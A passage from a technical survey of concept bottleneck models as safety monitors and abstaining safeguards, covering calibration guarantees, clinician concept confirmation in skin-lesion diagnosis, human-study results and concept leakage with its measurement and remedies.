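If $\bar{y}$ is calibrated, then 90% of the lesions that receive 0.9, for example, are melanomas. Joren and colleagues prove that, in this case, the share of the system's answers that are right is at least $1-\tau$. The system answers "melanoma" only when $\bar{y}$ is above $1-\tau$, so more than that share of these answers are right. It answers "no melanoma" only when $\bar{y}$ is below $\tau$, so the share of these answers that are wrong is less than $\tau$. The overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies for the two kinds of answer. With $\tau = 0.15$, at least 85% of answers are right.

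This guarantee is limited because a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy count as equally bad errors. Suppose 1% of the lesions in a clinic are melanomas, and a system gives every lesion a 0.01 probability of being melanoma. The system is perfectly calibrated, answers every case and is 99% accurate, but it misses every melanoma. The guarantee also applies only to average accuracy over all answered cases, so accuracy can be lower for some groups of patients. Joren and colleagues warn that abstention may widen these differences.

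Few models are calibrated when training ends. Engineers can correct the probabilities afterwards, for instance with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the model's scores on labelled data. They can also treat $\bar{y}$ as a score rather than a probability and choose the $\tau$ that reaches the desired accuracy on a labelled set. Either way, the result holds only for cases like those in the labelled data, and another hospital's images may differ.

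### Averaging over uncertain concepts

The safeguard uses independent training, so its decision layer expects concept values of 0 or 1, but the concept detector supplies probabilities. Rounding them would discard the detector's doubt, since 0.51 would count as fully present. The safeguard instead runs the decision layer on every combination of present and absent concepts, and weights each output by the probability of that combination. For $k$ concepts with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$,

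$$f(p) = \sum_{c \in \{0,1\}^k} f(c) \prod_{j=1}^{k} p_j^{c_j} (1-p_j)^{1-c_j}$$

In an invented example, the detector gives "dots" a probability of 0.8 and "irregular vessels" a probability of 0.5.

| Dots | Irregular vessels | Probability of the combination | Decision layer's output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| present | absent | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
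| absent | present | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| present | present | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 |

The products add up to 0.595. With $\tau = 0.15$, the system answers only when the total is below 0.15 or above 0.85, so it abstains. Rounding both concepts up to 1 would have produced 0.95 and a confident prediction of melanoma.

The number of combinations doubles with each added concept. Seventeen concepts have 131,072 combinations, which a computer can handle because the decision layer is small. For much longer lists, Joren and colleagues suggest averaging over a random sample of combinations.

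The formula makes two independence assumptions, one of which is that the image holds no further information about the label once the concepts are known. If a lesion shows a sign of melanoma that is not on the list of concepts, the average does not account for it.

The other assumption is that the concepts are independent given the image, which allows the formula to multiply their probabilities. In practice, doubts about different concepts often have a common cause, such as a blurred image. Suppose five findings each have a probability of 0.5 and any one of them is enough for the diagnosis. Multiplying gives $1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$, so the system answers. But if the five findings always occur together, the correct probability is 0.5. The final probability can therefore be badly wrong even when every concept score is calibrated, so an engineer who relies on the guarantee has to check the calibration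 of the final probability too.

### Choosing the question

When the system abstains, it estimates how far each concept's true value would move the result. Let $q$ be the list of concept probabilities, and let $q_{j \leftarrow 1}$ be the same list with concept $j$ set to 1. Then

$$\text{Gain}_j = q_j (1 - q_j) \left( f(q_{j \leftarrow 1}) - f(q_{j \leftarrow 0}) \right)^2$$

This is the variance of the result after a person confirms or rejects concept $j$. The factor $q_j(1-q_j)$ is largest when the detector gives the concept a probability of 0.5, and the squared difference is large when the concept strongly affects the diagnosis.

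In the example, confirming "dots" would move the result to 0.675, and ruling them out would move it to 0.275. The gain is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.40^2 \approx 0.026$. Confirming "irregular vessels" would move the result to 0.86, and ruling them out would move it to 0.33, for a gain of $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.53^2 \approx 0.070$. The system therefore asks about the vessels. If the dermatologist confirms them, the result is 0.86 and the system answers "melanoma". Asking only about dots could not have led to an answer, because both 0.675 and 0.275 lie inside the band.

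If the vessels are absent, the output is 0.33 and the system still abstains. It can then ask about dots. If the dots are absent, the output falls to 0.05, which settles the case. If they are present, the output is 0.40, and the dermatologist still has to diagnose the lesion after answering two questions.

The system is unlikely to ask the clinician about a concept that the detector gets wrong with high confidence. If the detector gives irregular vessels a probability of 0.99 when there are none, the first factor of the gain is only about 0.01. The same error may also move the image out of the abstention band, in which case the system answers without anyone checking the image's concepts.

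Joren and colleagues apply the gain formula to a whole batch of images. Their procedure repeatedly selects the image and concept with the largest gain until it has used up a confirmation budget, which limits how much people have to check. An engineer can make concepts that take longer to confirm or need a specialist use more of the budget. Because the procedure compiles the list of confirmations before anyone answers, clinicians can work through it when they have time.

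### The skin-lesion tests

Joren and colleagues tested the safeguard on 616 images from Derm7pt, a set of skin lesion images labeled for a seven-point dermatological checklist. They turned the seven items into 17 yes-or-no concepts. The two tasks were detecting melanoma and detecting skin cancer, meaning melanoma or basal cell carcinoma. The black-box network received no help from people. The table gives coverage with a confirmation budget of 20%.

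| Task | Threshold $\tau$ | Black-box network | Safeguard without confirmation | Safeguard with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 0% | 4.3% | 52.9% |
| Melanoma | 0.10 | 0% | 14.3% | 72.9% |
| Melanoma | 0.15 | 0% | 14.3% | 100% |
| Melanoma | 0.20 | 0% | 34.3% | 100% |
| Skin cancer | 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Skin cancer | 0.10 | 0% | 36.6% | 39.0% |
| Skin cancer | 0.15 | 32.9% | 36.6% | 85.4% |
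| Skin cancer | 0.20 | 86.6% | 36.6% | 85.4% |

The safeguard has a large advantage on melanoma. On skin cancer at a threshold of 0.2, confirmation only brings it level with the black-box network, which needed no confirmations. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 82 images, so 85.4% and 86.6% differ by one image.

Averaging over the concepts increases coverage even when no clinician confirms a concept. At a threshold of 0.2, the same detector and decision layer covered 34.3% of melanoma cases and 36.6% of skin-cancer cases with averaging, compared with 18.6% and 11.0% without it.

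The black-box network's 0% coverage on melanoma shows that its probabilities never left the abstention band, but it doesn't measure the network's accuracy. The network may have ranked the lesions well but abstained too often, in which case recalibrating it would raise its coverage. A fairer comparison would set each system's threshold so that all have the same measured accuracy, then compare their coverage.

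The test images also differ from those a clinic would see, because Joren and colleagues balanced the classes so that about half the lesions were cancerous. If only 5% of a clinic's lesions were melanomas, but melanomas and harmless lesions looked just as they did in the test, a lesion with a calibrated melanoma probability of 0.9 in the test would have a probability of only about 0.32 in the clinic.

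Joren and colleagues write that confirmation should in principle always improve coverage, but their figures include exceptions. For skin cancer at a threshold of 0.2, coverage fell from 93.9% to 85.4% when the budget rose from 10% to 20%. The invented example shows how this can happen. When the dermatologist confirms irregular vessels, the result is 0.86 and the system answers. If the dermatologist then checks the next item on the list and finds no dots, the result falls to 0.50 and the system abstains again. That abstention may be justified, since the earlier confidence relied on dots that were not there.

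### The cost of checking, and imperfect checks

Coverage does not account for the work that confirmations require. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, a later paper from Ustun's group, subtract it:

$$\text{work saved} = \text{coverage} - \text{average share of concepts that a person checks}$$

If the 20% budget in the skin-lesion tests means a fifth of all possible concept checks, the safeguard saved about 65% of the work on skin cancer at a threshold of 0.2. The black-box network, which used no concept checks, saved 86.6%. On melanoma, the safeguard saved 80% of the work and the network saved none.

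Skirzyński and colleagues measured work saved on pictures of Sudoku boards, where the task is to decide whether a board is valid. Each of the 27 concepts is true if a particular row, column or block contains every digit once. The target was 99% accuracy among answered boards. On low-resolution pictures, a concept bottleneck model answered 58.8% of boards without help, 70.6% when a person checked up to three concepts on each board where the model had abstained, and 88.5% when the person checked all 27. The work saved was 58.8%, 66.6% and 66.6%, respectively, so checking more than three concepts let the model answer more boards but saved no additional work overall.

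A black-box network covered only 4.3% of these boards, but Sudoku suits concepts unusually well because its 27 rules define the label exactly. In a test on sharper pictures, a person checked every concept on the boards each model had abstained on, and so knew whether those boards were valid. Even on this task, three of the four kinds of concept model still abstained on 38% to 49% of those boards, because their decision layers had low confidence when a board broke only a few rules.

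In all these tests, the confirmations came from stored labels, so the simulated person never made a mistake. Skirzyński and colleagues studied imperfect checking in a second task, classifying cartoon robots by their body parts. The bottleneck model was 84.5% accurate without corrections, compared with 88% for a black-box network.

| Concepts checked per robot | Perfect person | Person who is right 80% of the time |
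|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% |
| All uncertain concepts | 92.0% | 86.0% |

A fallible person helps most by checking only one concept. After that, they probably replace more correct scores with mistakes. Which concepts they get wrong also matters. A language model about as accurate as the simulated person achieved only 11% of the improvement from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the simulated person. The language model's mistakes were mostly about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Something similar could happen in a clinic if the findings that a detector often gets wrong are also difficult for clinicians.

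A correct confirmation can also make the result worse. In the invented example, suppose a lesion has dots but no irregular vessels, while the detector confidently reports irregular vessels and no dots. The output is 0.50 and should be 0.40. If a dermatologist adds the dots but misses the vessel error, the output rises to 0.95 and the system confidently answers "melanoma".

*TRACE* (2026), which uses a concept bottleneck model to assess how brain tumours respond to treatment, reports this kind of harm. Correcting more than two randomly chosen concepts made the model perform worse than correcting none. Many of its concepts depend on each other, such as a tumour measurement, the percentage change calculated from it and a flag for whether that change exceeds a limit. Correcting one but not the others leaves the model with a contradictory description. Starting with the concepts that had the largest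 individual effect instead raised performance sharply over about five corrections.

Developers can try to limit the harm from corrections by training a model for the worst possible one. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that this training made breast-ultrasound models less responsive to corrections in general. It reduced that harm, but in all 21 comparisons it reduced the benefit of corrections by more. On one collection of images, harm fell by 0.039 and benefit by 0.073, measured as changes in the model's prediction loss.

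Establishing a reliable concept value can take a lot of work. To label the images in that study, two specialists with eight and nine years' experience examined them independently, and a third with 16 years' experience settled each disagreement. A clinician answering a safeguard's question during a working day does not have two other specialists to check the answer.

Other simulations in medical imaging also make generous assumptions. *NeRD* (2026) reports that correcting an average of 2.26 concepts per case raised accuracy on Derm7pt from 80.8% to 85.8%. But it corrected only cases already known to be misdiagnosed, and a clinic cannot know in advance which cases those are. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), correcting every wrong concept raised the AUROC for diagnosis by 0.139 on lung nodules but by only 0.011 on breast masses. The paper calls this test idealised because it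 assumes that someone knows which concepts are wrong.

### What people gain from seeing and correcting concepts

Studies with real participants show more modest results. To isolate the value of concepts, a study has to include people who see the model's answer but not the concepts, because AI help usually improves performance by itself. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports improvements in 76 of 87 comparisons between people with and without AI, but finds that explanations had both positive and negative effects.

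Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants in total. One task was to spot fraudulent emails, and the other was to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model got right. Participants either worked alone, saw the model's answer, saw the answer with six concepts, or saw both and could change the concepts to update the answer.

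| Support | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

Adding concepts to the model's answer made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy in either study. The model alone was 80% accurate on these items, and even the best-supported groups were only about three percentage points more accurate. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. A safety monitor needs to provide this kind of benefit, but it did not appear in the sparrow study.

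People often failed to correct the model's mistakes. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts in emails and 33% of those in sparrows. They also changed 9% and 5% of the correct ones, respectively. A safeguard that asks about a specific concept might work better, because the person does not have to find the mistake first.

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. With those people excluded, the group that could change concepts got 86% of the sparrows right, significantly more than the 79% of people who saw only the answer. But the people who used the feature may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the whole difference, because excluding inactive participants made no difference in the email study. They suggest that concepts help most when people find the task difficult but can easily recognise the concepts. They had deliberately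 chosen sparrow pictures in which all six concepts were clearly visible, so the concepts were easy to recognise.

The participants in those studies were non-experts recruited online. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise to diagnose ten skin images each with a concept bottleneck model. The seven clinicians who changed concept scores had an average accuracy of 78.6%, compared with 78.0% for the other five, which is no evidence of a benefit.

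The clinicians' changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept scores, but they did not generally improve the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighs concepts differently than people do. Nearly half of the changes looked like experiments to see how the model would react rather than attempts to correct it. With 12 clinicians and no group that saw only the diagnosis, the study could not have detected a small benefit.

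The most favourable result from clinicians comes from Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with only an AI system's diagnosis, then also with a named characteristic and the region where it appeared. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. With the explanations, 34 of them did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

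Each dermatologist judged the same 16 images twice, always with the explanations the second time, so some of the improvement may come from having a second look. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember few medical images, but they acknowledge the problem. Their AI system has separate output layers for the diagnosis and the characteristics. The characteristics may help a dermatologist examine the lesion, but the system does not compute the diagnosis from them, so correcting a characteristic would not change the diagnosis.

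Their earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), found no significant improvement in accuracy. It showed dermatologists every characteristic the system predicted, including doubtful ones, whereas the later study showed only the one predicted with the most confidence. A conceptual safeguard does roughly the opposite of the later study, since it tends to ask clinicians about concepts that the detector predicts with low confidence. That is a sensible way to get information from a clinician, but a doubtful concept would be a poor explanation.

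Explanations can also raise confidence without a clear gain in accuracy. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten ultrasound clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from scans. Seeing the model's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations lowered it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant improvement, and some clinicians did worse, yet the group's confidence rose. The explanations were similar parts of earlier scans, so the result may not apply to named concepts, but it is a reason for caution about studies that ask only for opinions. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025), for instance, relies on ratings from three dermatologists, who found its reports clinically relevant.

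Clinicians may also accept a named finding because the AI system reported it. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, a system that names findings such as a misplaced vessel raised readers' AUROC from 0.689 to 0.900. But when the system missed a finding, readers accepted the omission in 70% of cases, and they accepted most of the findings it reported wrongly. A safeguard that displays "irregular vessels: 0.8" while asking for confirmation could therefore lead a clinician to confirm a wrong guess. Hiding the score until the clinician has answered would reduce that risk.

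Radiologists have shown the opposite tendency. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. AI advice did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight, and uncertain advice made them less accurate. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI system read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they are unsure themselves. A conceptual safeguard similarly handles the confident cases and withholds its uncertain diagnoses, but it also asks clinicians about a single concept. None of these studies tested whether clinicians answer such questions accurately, or faster than they could diagnose the whole image.

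## Concept leakage, when a score carries more than its name says

When a clinician confirms a concept, or an operator reads one in an alarm, they assume that its score reflects only that concept. With leakage, the score also carries other information, which can make the monitor more accurate but its explanations false.

A hypothetical driving monitor must raise an alarm when an object detector mistakes a toy car for a real one. Toy cars and real cars are equally common among the image patches, and the concept "headlight visible" is true of every patch. The concept detector scores it 0.90 on real cars and 0.97 on toys, perhaps because toys have oversized headlights. A decision layer that raises an alarm above 0.935 therefore sorts every patch correctly. The operator then reads that a visible headlight caused the alarm, which can't be the reason because real cars have visible headlights too.

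Mutual information measures the size of such a leak in bits. It is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty $H$ about the label $Y$:

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

With two equally common kinds of car, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. The true concept is the same for both kinds, so it provides 0 bits about $Y$, while the score provides the full 1 bit. A real detector's scores would overlap. If a fifth of the cars of each kind got the other kind's score, the score would provide only 0.28 bits, but a monitor that used it would still be right 80% of the time.

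*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. Here $C_i$ is the true value of concept $i$ and $\hat{C}_i$ is its score.

- Task leakage means that a score is more informative about the label than the true concept is: $I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$. The headlight score is an example.
- Inter-concept leakage means that a score is more informative about another concept than the true concept is: $I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$. This would happen if the headlight score also rose whenever a wheel was in view.

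A check of concept accuracy would miss the headlight leak. Both scores are far above 0.5 and the headlight is always there, so the detector is 100% accurate. A human correction does expose the leak, but it turns a correct decision into a wrong one. When someone confirms the detector's finding of a headlight on a real car, the score rises from 0.90 to 1, which is above the 0.935 threshold, and the monitor raises a false alarm.

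### How training produces leakage

A soft score can take any value between 0 and 1, instead of just the two values of a hard score, so it can vary in ways unrelated to the concept. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts cannot separate them. But if the detector scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, the decision layer can tell them apart by comparing the two scores.

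Joint training, which minimises the total penalty $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, rewards this kind of code. The penalty for a concept that is present is commonly $-\ln$ of its score. If every car in the example scored 0.97, lowering the real cars to 0.90 would raise the average concept penalty by about 0.04, but the label penalty could fall from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to almost zero. The leak therefore lowers the total unless $\lambda$ is above about 18. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for the knee X-rays and $\lambda = 0.01$ for the birds.

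Sequential training also leaks, even though it freezes the concept detector before the decision layer learns anything about the label. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this with pictures of handwritten digits. The experiment used the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were then false for every picture, so their true values could not help to tell odd digits from even ones. Accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

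This happens because a score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between having the concept and lacking it. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so a score for "is a 4" can help to tell other digits apart. In the experiment, both scores followed the main direction in which the pictures varied, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues found that meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, leaked in the same way, and that using more of them increased the leakage.

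Independent training prevents the decision layer from learning the code. The layer trains only on true values, so in the toy-car example its input would be 1 for every patch and it could do no better than chance.

### One concept that did the work of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues retrained the arthritis-severity models of Koh and colleagues with one of the ten X-ray findings at a time. They compared the results with those of an oracle, a model that receives the true value of the same finding. The table gives the root mean square error, with the one-finding results averaged over the ten findings.

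| Model | One finding | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Oracle with true values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint model with one finding did almost as well as the joint model with ten. Predicting severity from a single true finding gives an error of about 0.69, so the joint model's score for that finding must have carried most of what the model knew about severity, including information the finding's name does not cover. The sequential models had slightly lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten findings, although Margeloiu and colleagues describe them as similar to it. This fits the smaller leak that Mahinpei and colleagues found in sequential training.

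In a second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, each example has three independent hidden numbers, and the label is 1 if at least two of them are positive. The model has concepts for only two of the numbers. If both are positive, the label is certainly 1, and if neither is, it is 0. If just one is positive, the label depends on the missing number and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Half of the examples with each label are uncertain in this way, so a quarter of all comparisons between a 1 and a 0 are ties, and the best possible AUROC from these two concepts alone is $1 - 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted whether the missing number was positive, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

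This leak also distorted the explanation, because the decision layer's weights made one concept look more important than it was under the true rule. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unnamed score to absorb the missing information, but the named scores still leaked, and the unnamed score did not reliably match the missing concept. In a separate test on digits, forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated did not stop leakage either.

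### Measuring leakage

Both experiments detect leakage by finding a model that beats the oracle, which is the best possible result from true concepts. This test is convincing when it succeeds, but it can miss a lot of leakage. With all ten findings, the oracle's error on the X-rays is 0.16 and the joint model's is 0.42, so the joint model could be leaking heavily and still do much worse than the oracle.

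Shuffling the concept labels avoids this problem. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly reassigned the labels among the training images and retrained each model. The labels then had no relation to the images, so the accuracy of a model that depended on the concepts' meaning should have fallen to chance, which is 1% for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. This happened to a model with hard scores, but the label-free CBM, which learns to reproduce CLIP's similarities, was 65.3% accurate with shuffled concepts and 64.8% with the real ones. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that the names of its concepts matter.

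A monitor's developers could test for concept leakage by retraining it on shuffled concept labels and counting how many errors it still catches. The test requires another training run but no additional labelling. It measures how much information the concept scores can carry beyond what their names describe, but a monitor trained on real labels may use less of that information.

Park also gave trained models the true values of some concepts, which should help a decision layer that relies on the concepts' meaning. On CIFAR-10, revealing 50 of 143 concepts raised the hard-score model's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% but lowered the label-free CBM's from 86.7% to 77.8%. Replacing the label-free CBM's scores had removed information that its decision layer was using.

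Other researchers estimate the leaked information directly. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods (2025)* treats leakage as a form of shortcut learning that arises when the concepts do not contain everything the input reveals about the label, and proposes a measure based on information theory. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a measure that is easy to read. They pick a property $N$ of the image that is not on the concept list, such as an object's position, and compute

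$$\frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)}{H(N)}$$

where $C$ stands for the true concepts and $Z$ for the values that the decision layer receives. The result is the share of the uncertainty about $N$ that those values remove beyond what the true concepts already remove. Without leakage it is zero.

On MPI3D, a set of pictures of a robot arm with various objects, this share was 28% for a jointly trained bottleneck model, 35% for an ordinary network without concepts, and 43% for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a whole vector and so has more room for other information. The bottleneck model even kept 7% of the information about a property irrelevant to its label.

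Nobody can compute these entropies exactly for a neural network, so Almudévar and colleagues train two small networks and compare them. One predicts $N$ from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true concepts and the scores together. If the second network fails to detect information subtly encoded in the scores, the leakage estimate will be too low. The measure also covers only unnamed properties that have labels.

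### Remedies and their costs

Independent training loses little accuracy when the concepts nearly define the label, as in the X-ray experiments of Koh and colleagues. On their bird photographs, it was clearly less accurate than joint training.

Hard scores remove small differences. When scores are rounded at 0.5, 0.90 and 0.97 both become 1, and the toy-car monitor can only guess. How much accuracy a real model loses depends on how much label information the leak was supplying that the concepts lacked. In Park's comparison of jointly trained models, switching from soft to hard scores lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on birds, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. On MPI3D, where Almudévar and colleagues had chosen concepts that barely predict the label, two models with hard scores were 24% accurate, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary bottleneck model.

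Havasi and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost with hard scores to two causes. The first is missing concepts, for which they add a side channel. The second is that most detectors predict each concept separately, although some combinations are impossible. For example, an animal with fur does not have scales. A decision layer can learn such patterns from soft scores but not from hard ones, so they have the detector predict concepts in sequence, each prediction using the earlier ones. Park's model instead learns typical combinations, such as black wings with a black body, and uses them to update the other concepts when a person corrects one. With hard scores, it was 72.4% accurate on birds, compared with 67.5% for the soft model. After five corrections it reached 96.9%, while an ordinary hard-score model reached 76.8%. Models can therefore achieve at least part of the accuracy that leakage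 provides without relying on leakage.

Hard scores can still leak information. If an engineer set the threshold for the headlight score at 0.95 instead of 0.5, real cars would get a 0 and toys a 1, and the score would again leak the full bit of information. An engineer might well end up with 0.95 after trying many thresholds and keeping the one that gave the best alarms. A long list of concepts can also leak information, because each additional yes or no narrows down which input it was. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts could capture more about the data than one would expect.

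Some remedies keep soft scores and try to clean them. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, report that they obtained leak-free soft scores with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random neurons switched off. Almudévar and colleagues change the training objective. They argue that an ordinary bottleneck model has to make each score contain its concept, but nothing in its training stops the score from containing other things. Their minimal CBM adds a penalty for that. In simplified form, it minimises

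$$L_Y + \beta L_C + \gamma \sum_j \left( z_j(x) - m(c_j) \right)^2$$

Here $z_j(x)$ is the raw score for concept $j$ before it is converted to a probability, and $m(c_j)$ is a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The last term reaches zero only if the raw score depends only on the concept. Headlight scores of 0.90 and 0.97 correspond to raw scores of about 2.2 and 3.5, and training would pull both towards 3. Training also adds random noise to the raw scores, which masks small differences that remain.

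The next table compares an ordinary bottleneck model with a minimal CBM under the strongest penalty. Leaked information is the share defined above, measured for properties relevant to the label.

| Images | Leaked information, ordinary | Leaked information, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
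| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy is not a defect, because the concepts never supported the higher figure. That is right if the goal is explanation. An engineer who saw accuracy fall from 99.9% to 24.9% would learn before deployment that the concept list was useless for the task, but would still have no working monitor. The remedy is also much less effective on photographs than on simple scenes. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by three percentage points and removed hardly any leakage.

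### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the aim should be to control leakage rather than eliminate it. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because nobody can name every relevant property in advance or afford to label them all. A model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and people will not use it.

"Benign" leakage in this sense has two requirements. The leaked information must cover what the named concepts lack, and it must sit apart from the part of the representation that changes when a person corrects a concept. The headlight score fails the second requirement, since confirming the headlight overwrites the only number that separates toys from real cars. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to training: the label penalty that the model incurs after all its concept scores have been replaced with true values,

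$$L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)$$

The decision layer then has to respond properly to corrected concepts and take only the remaining information from elsewhere.

The main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model with those 22 scores and 500 unnamed ones identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with only the 22 scores. Its concept scores were about as good (AUROC 0.937 against 0.939), and it benefited more from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights in each model's decision layer for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models. This is close to the 4.5 shared by two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting values. Without the additional training term, the overlap was 2.0.

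These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections. They are weaker evidence that the explanations are true, because the five largest weights can belong to named concepts while 500 smaller ones jointly determine the outcome. On at least a quarter of the test images, the leaky model was right and the strict model was wrong. Differences in training may explain some of these cases, but the 22 named scores were no more accurate in the leaky model, so the unnamed scores probably determined its answer in many of them.

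Even if a model responds well to corrections, its displayed scores aren't necessarily accurate either. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an otherwise ordinary network with the additional term and no concept penalty. It responded to corrections as a bottleneck model should, although its AUROC for the concepts was only 0.81.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model could be far less accurate without explaining any more. This is persuasive for a bird classifier, but people use a monitor's explanation to decide how to respond to an alarm. The operator of the toy-car monitor reads "headlight visible", sees a headlight in the patch and may dismiss a correct alarm. An engineer who trusts the same explanation may collect more pictures of headlights, which will not help the object detector recognise toys. The leak does not cause these problems if the alarm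 blocks the output and nobody reads the reason, but a black-box monitor would work just as well in that case.

Benign leakage could make such a monitor less misleading. Every car would get the same headlight score, and a separate unnamed score would distinguish the toys. The monitor could then report that the alarm came from unnamed evidence rather than the named concepts. The operator would know no more about this error than with a black-box monitor, but would not be misled. This works only if the design keeps the named and unnamed parts visibly separate. In a concept embedding model they share vectors, and Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that measuring their separation is probably intractable there.

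The defence largely leaves out safety. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the worry about shortcuts legitimate but regards it as a general problem of neural networks. The worry is harder to set aside for safety monitors, because a leaked cue can stop working or start to mislead when conditions change.

### Which monitors are exposed

Monitors are most exposed to concept leakage when they learn their concept scores and alarms together from examples of right and wrong outputs, because any cue that predicts an error can then affect the scores. A driving monitor with carefully trained body-part scores is exposed in the same way if engineers later fine-tune the whole monitor on the object detector's errors.

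Leakage can also enter through the concept labels, as with the corrected text labels of Sun and colleagues. Hard scores and independent training would not help there, because the labels contain the answer. Comparing the scores with the training labels would not reveal the leakage either.

Each cell of a semantic heatmap compares two soft scores, although its value of 1 or 0 makes it look like a hard concept. "Fur > tail" is the same comparison that reveals cats in the example of Havasi and colleagues. In tests by Hu and colleagues, adversarial images labelled "truck" stood out on comparisons such as "mane > beak". Trucks have neither a mane nor a beak, so the true concepts are tied and carry no information about whether the answer is right. Anything such a comparison contributes to detection is therefore leakage. This leakage helps the monitor catch attacks, but it is also why the explanation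 makes so little sense.

The conceptual safeguard of Joren and colleagues is better protected against leakage, because its decision layer learns only from true concept values. Written rules over thresholded concepts are safer still in one respect, because a person fixes them in advance. GAVEL's rule "threaten AND taxation", for example, cannot learn to use extra information hidden in the concept scores. The thresholds could still let in a little leakage, because Rozenfeld and colleagues set them using harmful conversations.

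Neither design ensures that a detector responds to the concept it is named after. Margeloiu and colleagues examined bird detectors using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The "wing pattern" detector responded to the whole bird, and the "leg colour" detector did not respond to the legs, even with independent training. They caution that saliency maps may not suit this purpose. But the result has a plausible explanation. Every training photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a detector can recognise the species and infer the colour of its legs. It would then report the usual leg colour for a bird whose legs are hidden in the grass.

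## Incomplete concept sets

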